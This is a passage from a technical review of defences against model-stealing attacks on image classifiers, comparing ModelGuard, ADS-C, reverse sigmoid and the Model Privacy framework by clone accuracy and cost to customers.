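ModelGuard-S gave the lowest clone accuracy under the partial Bayes attack at every budget tested, from 0.25 to 2.0. The other adjustable defences had little effect until the budget was above about 1.5.

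The result looks different for attackers who can't sample around the true clean answers. The next table gives the highest clone accuracy from attacks that don't need those samples, which excludes the partial Bayes attack and D-DAE+. The remaining attacks are direct training, label-only training, smoothing, D-DAE, and S4L, which also trains the clone to recognize rotated images. For services that keep the top label, the table also includes attacks that Tang and colleagues ran only against the label-only service, such as smoothing the labels.

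| Defence | Caltech256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 80.8 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 86.2 |
| MAD | 80.2 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 86.2 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 77.4 | 52.1 | 64.1 | 84.8 |
| ModelGuard-W | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |
| Top label only | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |

The last three rows are identical because smoothed labels are the best attack in all of them. Against these attackers, ModelGuard-W protects the model as well as ModelGuard-S does. When ModelGuard-W defends the service, D-DAE produces a less accurate clone than direct training does, for example 51.0% compared with 56.0% on Caltech256, even though the D-DAE attacker knows the defence exactly. The argument that ModelGuard-S protects better than ModelGuard-W therefore depends on attacks that use information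 from around the true answers. A real attacker could probably do better than D-DAE, but it's hard to say by how much.

*QUEEN* supports the pattern on CIFAR-10. It tested only ModelGuard-W, on the grounds that this version is better than ModelGuard-S in most cases, which is the opposite of what Tang and colleagues recommend. The clone reached 74.9% with direct training, 64.7% with D-DAE, 83.8% with labels alone and 85.2% with the partial Bayes attack, compared with 87.4% for an undefended service.

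### ModelGuard-S compared with labels alone

Tang and colleagues report a lower maximum clone accuracy for ModelGuard-S than for the label-only service on three of the four tasks, such as 59.7% against 61.2% on CIFAR-100. This can't be a real advantage, because the label-only service's higher figures come from an attack that smooths the labels, and an attacker could do the same with the labels that ModelGuard-S returns. If that attack is counted, both services have the same maximum on those three tasks. On the bird task, the clone reaches 55.6% accuracy against ModelGuard-S, using the partial Bayes attack, and 53.3% against the label-only service.

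Smoothing needs more queries, because the attacker sends three altered versions of each image, or 150,000 queries in total. An attacker limited to 50,000 queries still gains from the probabilities ModelGuard-S returns. Without samples from around the true answers, the best clone is more accurate than the best label-only clone by 3.9 points on the birds, 2.0 on CIFAR-100, 1.1 on Caltech256 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

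The difference is larger for an attacker with few real images. With Jacobian-based queries that started from 1,000 images, the Caltech256 clone reached 41.6% when trained directly on ModelGuard-S's answers, compared with 29.9% when trained on labels alone. This weakness matters only if the attacker can't find enough photographs for Knockoff Nets.

ModelGuard-S is therefore close to the best that a label-preserving defence can do, but how much protection this gives depends on the task. The best clone of a service defended by ModelGuard-S is less accurate than the best clone of an undefended one by about 16 percentage points on the birds, 7 on Caltech256, 5 on CIFAR-100 and less than 2 on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, with only ten classes, no defence that keeps the top label can do much.

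### The assumptions behind the bound

Measuring error with cross-entropy instead of squared error changes little for recovery. The best guess is still the average of the possible clean vectors, because a guess's expected cross-entropy depends on those vectors only through their average. Tang and colleagues also extend their bound to cross-entropy, with half the constant.

A larger problem is that a clone can label images accurately even when the attacker can't recover the clean probabilities well. A service that returns only labels leaves the attacker very uncertain about those probabilities, yet a CIFAR-10 clone trained on the labels is 83.5% accurate. The entropy bound guarantees some error in the recovered probability vectors, but not in the clone's labels.

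The bound covers only recovery from the returned vectors, but a real attacker also has the images. A photograph of a husky suggests that the missing probability belongs to wolf rather than truck, and a clone trained on many similar images can make that inference. Smoothing also uses the images, and against ModelGuard-S it produced more accurate clones than the partial Bayes attack on both CIFAR tasks. A bound for such attackers would have to use the uncertainty that remains once they know the images, which on average can't be larger than the uncertainty without them.

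An attacker with unlimited queries could learn more by gradually blending one photograph into another and watching for the points where ModelGuard-S switches to a different stored vector. At some of these switches, the clean vector is exactly ε away from a stored vector that the attacker has already seen, which gives an equation for the clean probabilities. Enough equations from nearby images might narrow those probabilities down considerably. Tang and colleagues did not test this kind of probing, and their defence against repeated queries only ensures that identical images get identical answers.

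*ModelGuard* excludes randomized defences because an attacker can average repeated answers, but averaging works only if the service adds new noise each time. A service could instead choose random noise once for each image and reuse it, so repeating the query would reveal nothing new. *Model Privacy* (2025) allows the perturbations of different answers to depend on one another in any way, which includes reusing noise like this.

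It is cautious but reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because D-DAE can identify some defences from their answers. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for encoders, which return a list of features instead of class probabilities. Its attack has the same two stages, detection and recovery, and raises the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%. ModelGuard-S relies less on secrecy than the earlier defences, because an attacker who knows the algorithm and every stored vector still can't tell which clean vector in a group produced a particular answer.

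## ADS-C, a perturbation that never changes the top label

ADS-C, which Ullah and Khojasteh published as a preprint in July 2026, relies more on secrecy than ModelGuard-S does. The service keeps a small proxy model hidden from customers and uses it to estimate which classes would most harm a clone. It then raises those classes' probabilities as far as it can without changing the top label.

The perturbation comes from a defence for language models. A competitor can train a clone on the reasoning that a language model writes out, so *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) altered the probabilities from which the model draws each next token (a word or part of one). On mathematics problems, the protected model could keep 70% accuracy while a clone trained on its text ended up worse than before the training. Making the choice of tokens more random did the same harm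 to the clone but lowered the protected model's accuracy to 20%. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that at low and mild strengths the protection almost vanished after further training that rewarded the clone for correct answers.

Ullah and Khojasteh expected the perturbation to work better on classifiers than on language models, because a classifier's clone is trained on every entry of the returned vector, not just on a sampled token. At first, though, it worked badly on classifiers.

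### Scoring classes with two copies of a proxy

Let ℓ be the proxy's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the protected model on held-out images, and let g be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the proxy's weights w. If the defender trained the proxy for one small step on an input labelled as class k, the weights would move along the gradient of log fₖ, where fₖ is the proxy's output for class k. This would change ℓ in proportion to the inner product ⟨g, ∇log fₖ⟩.

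This is the steering score from gradient redirection, with g as the chosen direction instead of a vector of ones. Because the score is the rate at which log fₖ rises as the weights move along g, the defender can estimate it without computing a gradient for each query:

1. Before the service opens, compute g once and store two frozen copies of the proxy, with weights w + δg and w − δg for a small δ.
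2. Run each query through both copies.
3. Give class k the score Δₖ = (log fₖ⁺ − log fₖ⁻)/(2δ), where f⁺ and f⁻ are the outputs of the two copies.

The first copy matches the protected model slightly less closely than the proxy does, and the second slightly more closely. A class gets a high score if the first copy assigns it a higher probability than the second does.

Instead of moving a fixed amount of probability to the highest-scoring class, antidistillation sampling adds λΔₖ to every class's log-probability and rescales:

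ŷₖ = yₖ exp(λΔₖ) / Σⱼ yⱼ exp(λΔⱼ)

The strength λ is the defender's setting. Suppose dog, wolf and truck have scores of −0.5, 1 and 4 for the husky photograph.

| Strength λ | Returned probabilities (dog, wolf, truck) | Top label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | dog |
| 0.5 | (0.47, 0.40, 0.13) | dog |
| 0.75 | (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) | wolf |
| 1 | (0.19, 0.33, 0.48) | truck |

Truck gains fastest, but wolf overtakes dog first because it started closer.

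### Confident answers and close calls

Ullah and Khojasteh first used the same perturbation strength, λ, for every answer. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 0.5, the protected model lost 12.2 percentage points of accuracy and the clone only 5.9. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 11.3 and 9.6 points. A provider could get a similar result by deploying a worse classifier. With λ up to about 0.2, neither model lost more than 2 points on either dataset.

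The perturbation has little effect at low strengths because it multiplies the existing probabilities, and a confident classifier leaves very little probability outside the top class. On CIFAR-10, the median top probability is above 0.99999, and the other nine classes typically share about 0.0000008. At λ = 0.2, the fastest-gaining class typically grows about 26-fold relative to the top class but stays far below 0.0001. The other classes share a median of 0.006 on CIFAR-100 and 0.0004 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the confidence to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes, since their Tiny-ImageNet classifier is a strong pretrained network. Language models spread their probability over more than 50,000 tokens, so the original method had more probability outside the top token to multiply.

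On 13.4% of CIFAR-100 images, the top class leads the runner-up by less than one log-unit, so it is less than 2.7 times as likely. On a tenth of the images, it leads by more than 15 log-units. The scores are calculated without using this lead. The rank correlation between the lead and the speed of the fastest-gaining rival class was only 0.12, so answers with small leads are perturbed about as strongly as those with large ones. As λ grows, the answers with small leads change label first, and at λ = 0.5, 26.1% of CIFAR-100 answers had a new top label.

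Changing the top label hurts customers more than the attacker. Moving an answer from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) can make a correct label wrong, but it barely changes what the attacker's clone learns. On CIFAR-100, changed labels caused all of the protected model's 12.2-point drop in accuracy, but only 3.1 points of the clone's 5.9-point drop. The other 2.8 points came from perturbations that kept the top label and so did not reduce the protected model's accuracy.

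### A separate limit for each answer

ADS-C keeps the scores but reduces λ on answers whose label would otherwise change. Let t be the top class, and let dⱼ = log yₜ − log yⱼ be its lead over rival j. For each unit of λ, the rival gains cⱼ = Δⱼ − Δₜ. Rescaling multiplies every entry by the same number and leaves the leads alone, so after the perturbation the lead is dⱼ − λcⱼ. Keeping the rival at least a small reserve m behind requires

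λ ≤ (dⱼ − m)/cⱼ

for every rival that gains on the top class. ADS-C uses the smallest of these limits, or the requested λ if that is smaller still. If a gaining rival is already within m of the top class, the service returns the clean answer.

For example, suppose a rival class is 5.5 log-units behind the top class and gains 17.4 per unit of λ. With a reserve of 0.05, the value used in the main experiments, the limit on λ is (5.5 − 0.05)/17.4, or about 0.313. At λ = 0.5, the rival would gain 8.7 and finish 3.2 ahead, making it about 25 times as likely as the original top class. At the limit, it stays 0.05 behind. If no other class had any probability, the clean answer (0.996, 0.004) would then become about (0.512, 0.488).

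The median lead over the runner-up on CIFAR-100 is 5.5, and the median speed of the fastest-gaining rival is 17.4. The runner-up and the fastest-gaining rival are usually different classes, so a typical limit is higher than 0.313. Without any limit, CIFAR-100 answers change label at a median strength of 0.91.

The guarantee holds for every input with a single top class, however unusual. Ullah and Khojasteh checked the 50,000 query images for each CIFAR dataset at strengths of 2 and 3 and found no changed labels. ModelGuard already gave the same guarantee, and Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, treat defences that give it as an established category. ADS-C's advance is computing the limit with only a subtraction and a division for each rival class, without the solver in ModelGuard-W or the corner search in MAD-argmax.

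### Clones trained on probabilities and on labels

In the experiments, the attacker has the protected model's training images without their labels. The attacker sends each image to the model once, 50,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, and trains the clone for 50 epochs. The table shows accuracies in per cent, and each clone accuracy is an average over three runs. The protected model's accuracy is the same with and without ADS-C.

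| Dataset | Protected model | Clone, no defence | Clone, ADS-C at λ = 1 | Clone, ADS-C at λ = 3 | Clone, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23 | 47.34 | 37.16 | 29.95 | 47.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70 | 81.44 | 64.74 | 51.80 | 81.55 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07 | 47.84 | 45.19 | 34.51 | – |

ADS-C at λ = 3 lowers the accuracy of a clone trained on the probabilities by 17.4, 29.6 and 13.3 points. To do the same harm, the direct transfer, which uses a single λ for all answers, would lower the service's own accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points, so the per-answer limit is a large improvement.

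The last column matters more for an attacker who knows the defence, because the label-only bound leaves almost no protection here. An attacker who discards the probabilities loses 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. Ullah and Khojasteh correctly conclude that the defence reverses the incentive to train on the probabilities, because the labels now give a much better clone. But the defence only harms attackers who never compare the two clones, and they can do that with just the service's labels for some spare images.

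Labels do so well in this test because the protected model is so confident. Nearly every clean answer puts almost all its probability on one class, so the label contains nearly all the information in the vector. In the ModelGuard experiments, where the attacker sent unrelated photographs, clones trained on labels were 4 to 22 points less accurate than clones trained on clean probabilities. A label-preserving defence has more to protect in that setting, but Ullah and Khojasteh did not test ADS-C with unrelated photographs.

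The proxy also had the same architecture as the clone in every experiment, which may have helped the defence. The defender cropped and flipped images when training the protected model and the proxy, but the attacker did not when training the clones. Doing so would probably have improved the clones, whether or not they were trained on the probabilities.

### What "zero cost" omits

Ullah and Khojasteh say that users lose nothing, by which they mean that top-label accuracy stays the same, but the returned probabilities change a great deal. On CIFAR-100, at the recommended setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean probabilities y and the returned probabilities ŷ averages 0.8 to 0.9 nats. The divergence is Σₖ yₖ log(yₖ/ŷₖ), and nats are its unit when the logarithm is natural. If the clean probability of the top label t is close to 1, the divergence is close to −log ŷₜ, so 0.8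 to 0.9 nats corresponds to lowering that probability to between 0.41 and 0.45.

The per-answer limit explains why the confidence falls so far. Without it, a strength of 3 lowers the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, so the label changes on about 90% of the images it originally got right. ADS-C stops perturbing each of those answers just before the label would change, when the top class is about 1.05 times as likely as the second most likely class. The top probability is then at most 0.51. If a customer has a person review every answer with a confidence below 0.6, that person would have to review nearly all the classifier's answers.

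The second-ranked class is unreliable too. On 98% of CIFAR-100 images, the class ranked second after perturbation is at least five places below the top in the clean ranking. The customer may therefore see similar probabilities for the right class and one to which the protected model had assigned a very low probability.

Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the perturbation harms customers who use the whole vector, for example to calculate risks. They argue that most customers read only the label, so it harms almost only the attacker. But a service whose customers read only the label could withhold the probabilities instead. Unlike Tang and colleagues, who designed ModelGuard for customers who also need the confidence, Ullah and Khojasteh did not test whether the returned confidence still helps to detect unfamiliar images.

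The language-model version does similar hidden damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows reasoning that switches language or includes meaningless fragments but still reaches the right answer.

### Softening the answers first

If confident answers leave too little to perturb, the service could make them less confident first. Dividing the protected model's logits by a temperature T above 1 does this without changing the top label. It also divides the gap between the top logit and each of the others by T, so a perturbation needs only 1/T as much strength to change the top label. At a temperature of 4, a strength of 0.2 should change exactly as many labels as a strength of 0.8 does at a temperature of 1.

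The experiments confirmed this. At λ = 0.2 and without a per-answer limit, softening to T = 4 increased the perturbation's effect on the CIFAR-100 clone from 1.1 to 17.8 points, but the service lost 25.1 points. Softening without any perturbation made the CIFAR-100 clone 4.7 points more accurate, because the returned probabilities now showed which classes resemble each other. It did not help the attacker on CIFAR-10.

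Ullah and Khojasteh then tried softening with the per-answer limit in place. This version lowers only the top logit, and only on answers above a chosen confidence, so it never changes a label. At the same small λ, the softened defence harmed the clone more, by up to 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.2 on CIFAR-10. But the comparison is unfair, because softening had moved the answers by up to 0.49 nats on CIFAR-100 and 0.65 on CIFAR-10 before the perturbation began.

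The order reverses when both defences cause the same divergence. On CIFAR-100, the clone was 1.0 point less accurate under plain ADS-C than under the softened version at 0.5 nats, and 3.8 points less accurate at 0.9 nats. The softened version did better only below about 0.3 nats, by less than a point. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore recommend comparing defences at equal divergence. They did not compare ADS-C this way with reverse sigmoid, MAD or ModelGuard, so it remains unclear whether it lowers a clone's accuracy more than those defences do at the same divergence.

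### Allowing some wrong labels

An attacker who knows that ADS-C guarantees the top label never changes can trust every label. The attacker also knows that ADS-C leaves the probabilities unperturbed when the top two are nearly equal. Ullah and Khojasteh tested ways to remove these certainties by giving up part of the guarantee.

In one variant, the service applies the limit to each image with probability q and otherwise uses the full requested λ. It makes this choice once per image. The defender can predict the loss in accuracy before deployment. For example, the unrestricted perturbation at λ = 3 lowers accuracy by 64.0 points when applied to all CIFAR-100 images. With q = 0.9, a tenth of the images get that perturbation, so the expected loss is 6.4 points.

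| Dataset and setting, λ = 3 | Service's loss of accuracy | Clone, probabilities | Clone, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, q = 1 | 0 | 29.95 | 47.01 |
| CIFAR-100, q = 0.9 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10, q = 1 | 0 | 51.80 | 81.55 |
| CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 | 7.9 | 45.8 | 73.1 |

When the attacker uses the probabilities, the clone loses about five times as much for each point the service loses as it does with the unmodified perturbation. The attacker still does better by using only the labels, and Ullah and Khojasteh test the variant against that attack too. At q = 0.9, the label-only clone loses 1.35 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10 for each point the service loses. At q = 0.3, it loses only 0.81 and 0.97. The defence now does some harm to an informed attacker, but customers lose about as much. The label-only attack tested is also a basic one, and Black-Box Dissector, which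 helps a clone avoid learning wrong labels, might reduce the attacker's loss.

Another variant sets a minimum perturbation strength for every answer, so none is returned unperturbed. A minimum of 0.05 lowered the service's accuracy by 0.30 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10. The loss was small partly because the classifier had already misclassified many of the inputs whose top classes were nearly tied, and some of the changed labels were correct. The minimum made no measurable difference to either kind of clone, so its only benefit is that the attacker can no longer be certain which answers are unperturbed.

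Applying the full perturbation to all the images whose top classes were nearly tied hindered clones less than applying it to images chosen at random, even though it increased the divergence about twice as much. On CIFAR-100, with the service losing about 6 points, a clone trained on the probabilities reached 29.15% accuracy, compared with 25.9% under random selection and 29.95% under plain ADS-C. Perturbing near-ties evidently does little harm to a clone, so a larger average divergence does not necessarily mean better protection.

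### The missing recovery attack

As with other fixed perturbations, repeating a query reveals nothing new, but Ullah and Khojasteh did not test a learned recovery attack. They argue that the attacker would have to reconstruct a hidden gradient direction by querying the model, but leave the analysis to future work.

Hiding the proxy does not rule out recovery, since MAD also has a hidden proxy and D-DAE still undid much of its harm. ADS-C also leaves a detectable pattern, because at high strengths most answers have another class exactly 0.05 log-units below the top class. An attacker could train a substitute proxy on the returned labels and use it to estimate the scores. The estimates might be poor, but ADS-C itself relies on scores transferring between networks, since it must harm a clone the defender has never seen.

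In the published experiments, recovering the clean probabilities could have gained the attacker very little, because a clone trained on labels was within 0.3 points of one trained on clean probabilities. Recovery would matter more for a less confident classifier. For example, when the CIFAR-100 service softened its probabilities without perturbing them, a clone trained on them was about 5 points more accurate than one trained on labels.

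## How protection and its cost are measured

Researchers measure both protection and harm to customers in several ways, and they test against different attackers, so two papers can rank the same defences in opposite orders without either being wrong. For example, ADS-C does customers no harm if only wrong labels count, but a great deal if harm is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Three costs for one answer

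Reverse sigmoid at β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 turns clean probabilities of (0.98, 0.02) into (0.68, 0.32). Here are three ways to measure the cost:

- **Label error:** none, because the first class still has the higher probability.
- **Distortion:** |0.98 − 0.68| + |0.02 − 0.32| = 0.6, where the maximum is 2.
- **Divergence:** 0.98 log(0.98/0.68) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.32) = 0.303 nats.

If the clean probabilities are accurate, the divergence is the amount by which the perturbation raises a customer's average penalty, where the penalty is −log p and p is the probability the service gave to the correct class. The average penalty is 0.098 with the clean answer and 0.401 with the perturbed one, a rise of 0.303. The order of the vectors matters, since swapping them in the formula gives 0.639.

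The three measures can disagree about which change is worse.

| Clean | Returned | Label changes | Distortion | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.02) | (0.68, 0.32) | no | 0.60 | 0.303 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) | yes | 0.60 | 0.192 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | yes | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| (0.98, 0.02) | (1, 0) | no | 0.04 | infinite |

The last row shows what a label-only service returns. Its divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to a class that the protected model gave 2%. ModelGuard-W also returns exact zeros. Ullah and Khojasteh recommend comparing defenses at equal divergence, but that comparison can't include ModelGuard-W or a label-only service unless someone first replaces the zeros with small numbers.

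### What customers lose when the label is right

Suppose a company sends 10,000 photographs a day to a two-class service and acts automatically only when the confidence is above 0.9. With unperturbed probabilities, 8,000 photographs pass this threshold and staff check the other 2,000. Under reverse sigmoid at the settings above, no returned confidence exceeds about 0.70, so staff have to check all 10,000. The labels are unchanged, but at 30 seconds each, the 8,000 extra checks take about 67 hours of work a day.

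Lowering the threshold doesn't restore the old rule, because answers with clean confidences above 0.90 and answers with clean confidences between 0.67 and 0.90 are both returned with confidences between 0.60 and 0.70.

A smaller distortion can do more damage if it raises the reported confidence. With a budget of 0.4, gradient redirection might turn (0.75, 0.25) into (0.95, 0.05), and the company would act on a doubtful answer without checking it.

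Other uses depend on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its answers with a confidence of 0.98 are right 98% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If the clean probabilities are calibrated, a customer with enough labelled examples could learn what a returned 0.68 means on average, much as the Bayes attack does, but could not tell whether a particular 0.68 came from 0.98 or 0.832.

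The clean probabilities may be badly calibrated. If answers with a clean confidence of 0.98 are right only 83% of the time, a returned confidence of 0.83 would serve the customer better than the clean one. Distance from the clean answer therefore measures only how much the defence changed the answer. Measuring the harm to customers requires a test with true labels, such as the average penalty above.

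Customers also use low confidence to spot inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Reverse sigmoid can lower the confidence for a familiar photograph from 1.00 to 0.60 and for an unfamiliar one from 0.70 to 0.62, so a filter that rejects the less confident answer wrongly rejects the familiar photograph.

### Whose answers the average covers

Mazeika and colleagues compared defences at equal distortion and again at equal loss of service accuracy, and some of their rankings reversed. For example, among adaptive misinformation, MAD and GRAD² against an attacker with unrelated images, adaptive misinformation harmed the clone most on CIFAR-100 and least on the bird species at equal distortion, but least on CIFAR-100 and most on the birds at equal loss of accuracy.

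One reason is that they averaged the distortion over the attacker's queries. Adaptive misinformation is designed to distort the answers to those queries heavily and leave customers' answers alone, so this average counts the intended effect against the method. An average over customers' queries would show less distortion, at least for customers whose inputs resemble the training data.

An average also doesn't show how the distortion is spread across users' answers. An average distortion of 0.05 could mean 0.05 on every answer, or 1.0 on one answer in twenty and none on the rest. A limit on the distortion of each answer, like the budget in ModelGuard, prevents the second case if it is set below 1.0.

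### Clone accuracy and agreement

Protection can also be measured in more than one way, including by the clone's accuracy and by how often it agrees with the protected model. Suppose a protected model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. One clone also labels 80 correctly but makes its 20 mistakes on different images, so its accuracy is 80% and its agreement with the protected model is only 60%. A second clone gives the same label as the protected model on 90 images and mislabels the other 10, which the protected model had right, so its agreement is 90% and its accuracy is 70%. The first clone is more useful to a rival labelling service, even though the second imitates the protected model more closely.

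If the defence changes labels, a stolen copy's agreement can be measured against either the clean model or the defended service that customers see. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, reverse sigmoid changed 15% of the labels, so a perfect copy of the defended service would have agreed with the clean model on 85% of images.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure of success that all of them reported. They recommend reporting both the clone's accuracy and its agreement with the protected model, along with the protected model's own accuracy, because the clone's accuracy means little without that comparison. Some papers also report how many adversarial examples crafted on the clone fool the protected model. That figure depends heavily on how much the attacker may alter each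 image, and this limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers that gave details.

### Choices that move the result

The same attack on undefended classifiers produces clones of very different accuracy in different researchers' experiments. Knockoff Nets clones of CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 78.7% accuracy in Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, 87.3% in Tang and colleagues', and 89.8% in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments with unrelated images. Tang and colleagues' clone of a classifier defended by MAD reached 83.6%, higher than Orekondy and colleagues' clone of an undefended one. The accuracy of a defended classifier's clone is therefore informative only when compared with that of an undefended classifier's clone from the same experiment.

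Oliynyk and colleagues sort attackers by what they know: four kinds of query data, three kinds of output, and whether the clone has the same architecture as the protected model. This gives 24 combinations, and they consider comparisons fair only between attacks in the same combination. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter contain none. Few papers stated their assumptions explicitly, and some that did then ran tests that didn't match them.

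**Query data.** The attacker may have images from the protected model's own distribution, other images of the same kinds of thing, unrelated images, or none. Without the probabilities, the CIFAR-100 clone lost 0.3 points when Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker had the training images, and 10.5 points when Tang and colleagues' attacker had unrelated ones, though the classifiers also differed. Oliynyk and colleagues found that other images of the same kinds of thing are the least studied query data, although they think such images may be the most realistic for image classifiers. They also point out that attackers with strong knowledge are more useful for testing a defence, because they show the worst case.

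**Query budget.** In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, an attacker given only labels needs four times as many queries as one given probabilities to reach the same agreement with the original model, but reaches only slightly lower agreement with the same number of queries.

Most of the experiments in the 47 papers used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used more than 10,000. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which outsiders usually could not send queries. The second most common answer was that queries were unlimited, and some services allowed fewer than 1,000 or even fewer than 100. Oliynyk and colleagues want the query count to include queries used for validation. This matters when an attacker trains one clone on probabilities and another on labels, then keeps the better one.

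**Starting weights and architecture.** A clone that starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet already has useful visual features and needs to learn less from the service, so perturbed answers probably harm it less. Only 18 of the 47 papers reported the clone's starting weights: nine trained it from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both. When the attacker is assumed not to know the protected model's architecture, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend giving the clone a different one. A defence that uses a proxy also needs a test in which the proxy and the clone have different architectures, because a shared architecture may help the defender.

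On CIFAR-10, reverse sigmoid roughly halved the clone's agreement with the original model at Lee and colleagues' settings, but barely affected the clone at the gentler settings in *QUEEN*. Testing a rival defence at only one setting can make it look weak, so a fair comparison should plot protection against cost across the full range of settings, with equal effort spent on tuning each defence. Attacks also need careful tuning, because a badly tuned attack makes every defence look good.

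Research on adversarial examples already tests defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust their attack to it. Oliynyk and colleagues say that model stealing still needs comparable guidelines for evaluating defences. Until those exist, readers can judge a defence by the most accurate clone that any tested attack produced, rather than by the clone trained directly on the returned probabilities.

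The choice of dataset also limits what the literature can show. Of the 47 papers, 45 studied MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only eight studied CIFAR-100. On several of these easy tasks, labels alone are nearly enough to copy the model, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of any defence that preserves them. Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to use harder tasks and unmodified test sets, release their code and publish negative results.

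### The Model Privacy framework

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025), published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in April 2026, gives a statistical framework for comparing defences. In most of its theory, the clean answer to a query X is a single number, f*(X), and the service returns f*(X) + e.

An attack consists of a rule for choosing n queries and a learning algorithm that turns the answers into a clone f̂. A defence is a rule for choosing the perturbations e, each of which may depend on the other queries. The utility loss is the average loss between clean and returned answers on a customer's queries. The privacy level is the clone's expected error under the attacker's best choice of method:

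PL = min over attacks, max over f*, of E[ℓ(f*, f̂)]

Here ℓ is usually the squared error. Wang and colleagues compare defences only at equal utility loss, much as statisticians compare the power of tests at the same false-positive rate.

The formula takes the maximum over every model in some class, such as all functions of a given smoothness, which favours the defender. A high privacy level means that at least one model in the class is hard to steal, but a particular provider's model could be much easier to steal.

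### Independent noise and structured noise

The framework's central result is that the pattern of the noise affects how much of it an attacker can remove. An attacker can average away independent noise even without repeating a query, because any smooth clone averages over neighbouring inputs. If the service instead adds the same number to every answer, the mean squared change can be just as large, but averaging removes none of it.

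For an attacker who uses nearest neighbours, Wang and colleagues derive how fast the error falls with n. Let U be the utility loss, d the number of input dimensions and α the smoothness of f*, with α = 1 meaning that f* changes at a bounded rate. The error is at most of order n^(−2α/d) with no defence, (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) with independent noise, and U with a constant shift. No defence can raise this attacker's error above order U.

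The analysis also covers attackers who may use any learning algorithm, including kernel regression and neural networks. Independent noise gives the same rate as before. The defender can do better with long-range correlated noise, in which the correlation between two perturbations k places apart falls off slowly, like k^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1. This adds a term of order U·n^(−γ) to the error. For d = 2, α = 1 and a fixed U, the table shows what the attacker gains from 100 times as many queries.

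| Defence | Error shrinks like | Effect of 100 times as many queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−1) | error divided by 100 |
| Independent noise | n^(−1/2) | error divided by 10 |
| Correlated noise, γ = 0.1 | n^(−0.1) | error divided by 1.6 |
| Constant shift (nearest neighbours) | does not shrink | none |

A privacy level equal to U offers less protection than it suggests, because the clone is about as close to the clean model as the returned answers are. The attacker therefore gets roughly the service that customers pay for. An attacker with a few dozen true labels could also estimate a constant shift in the answers and subtract it. The framework allows for such side information, but the theorem assumes the attacker only applies nearest neighbours to the answers.

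The results also assume that customers and attackers draw their queries independently from the same distribution, which rules out the difference between their queries that adaptive misinformation exploits. They further assume that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch, so the defender can correlate the noise between similar inputs. If the service has to answer each query immediately, it can correlate the noise only in order of arrival, and the attacker may learn faster.

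The rates are also of little use for photographs. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the undefended rate implies that 50,000 queries reduce the error by less than 1% compared with a single query. Real clones do far better because image classifiers are much more regular than the hardest smooth function to learn. The distinction between noise that averages out and noise that doesn't is still useful, and it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that independent noise barely hindered a clone.

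Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear classifier that returns only labels. If the service flips each label independently with probability below one half, the clone's error still falls as 1/n, as it does with no defence. If the service shifts its decision boundary, the error stays at about U, because the clone learns the shifted boundary.

### Perturbations designed for one learning algorithm

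A defender who knows the attacker's algorithm can leave the attacker with an error larger than U. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who fits polynomials to a function of one variable and chooses the degree with a standard criterion that penalizes complexity. Without a defence, this attacker recovers the function exactly after finitely many queries. Independent noise typically leaves an error of order U/n, and a constant shift leaves an error of U.

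The proposed defence, Order Disguise, adds a perturbation shaped like a polynomial of much higher degree. The attacker's criterion then selects that high degree, and the clone fits the queried points but has large errors on rare extreme inputs that the attacker never sampled. Under conditions on the input distribution and the size of the perturbation, the ratio of the clone's error to the utility loss grows without limit as n increases.

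In a simulation with the quadratic f*(x) = (2x − 1)², 20 queries were enough to steal the undefended function. Of five defences, only Order Disguise made the clone's error larger than the utility loss. But an attacker who fixed the clone's degree at two would avoid the overfitting that the defence depends on. For kernel ridge regression, Wang and colleagues propose Kernel Confusion, which, like Order Disguise, is designed for a specific algorithm.

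### A test on hate speech

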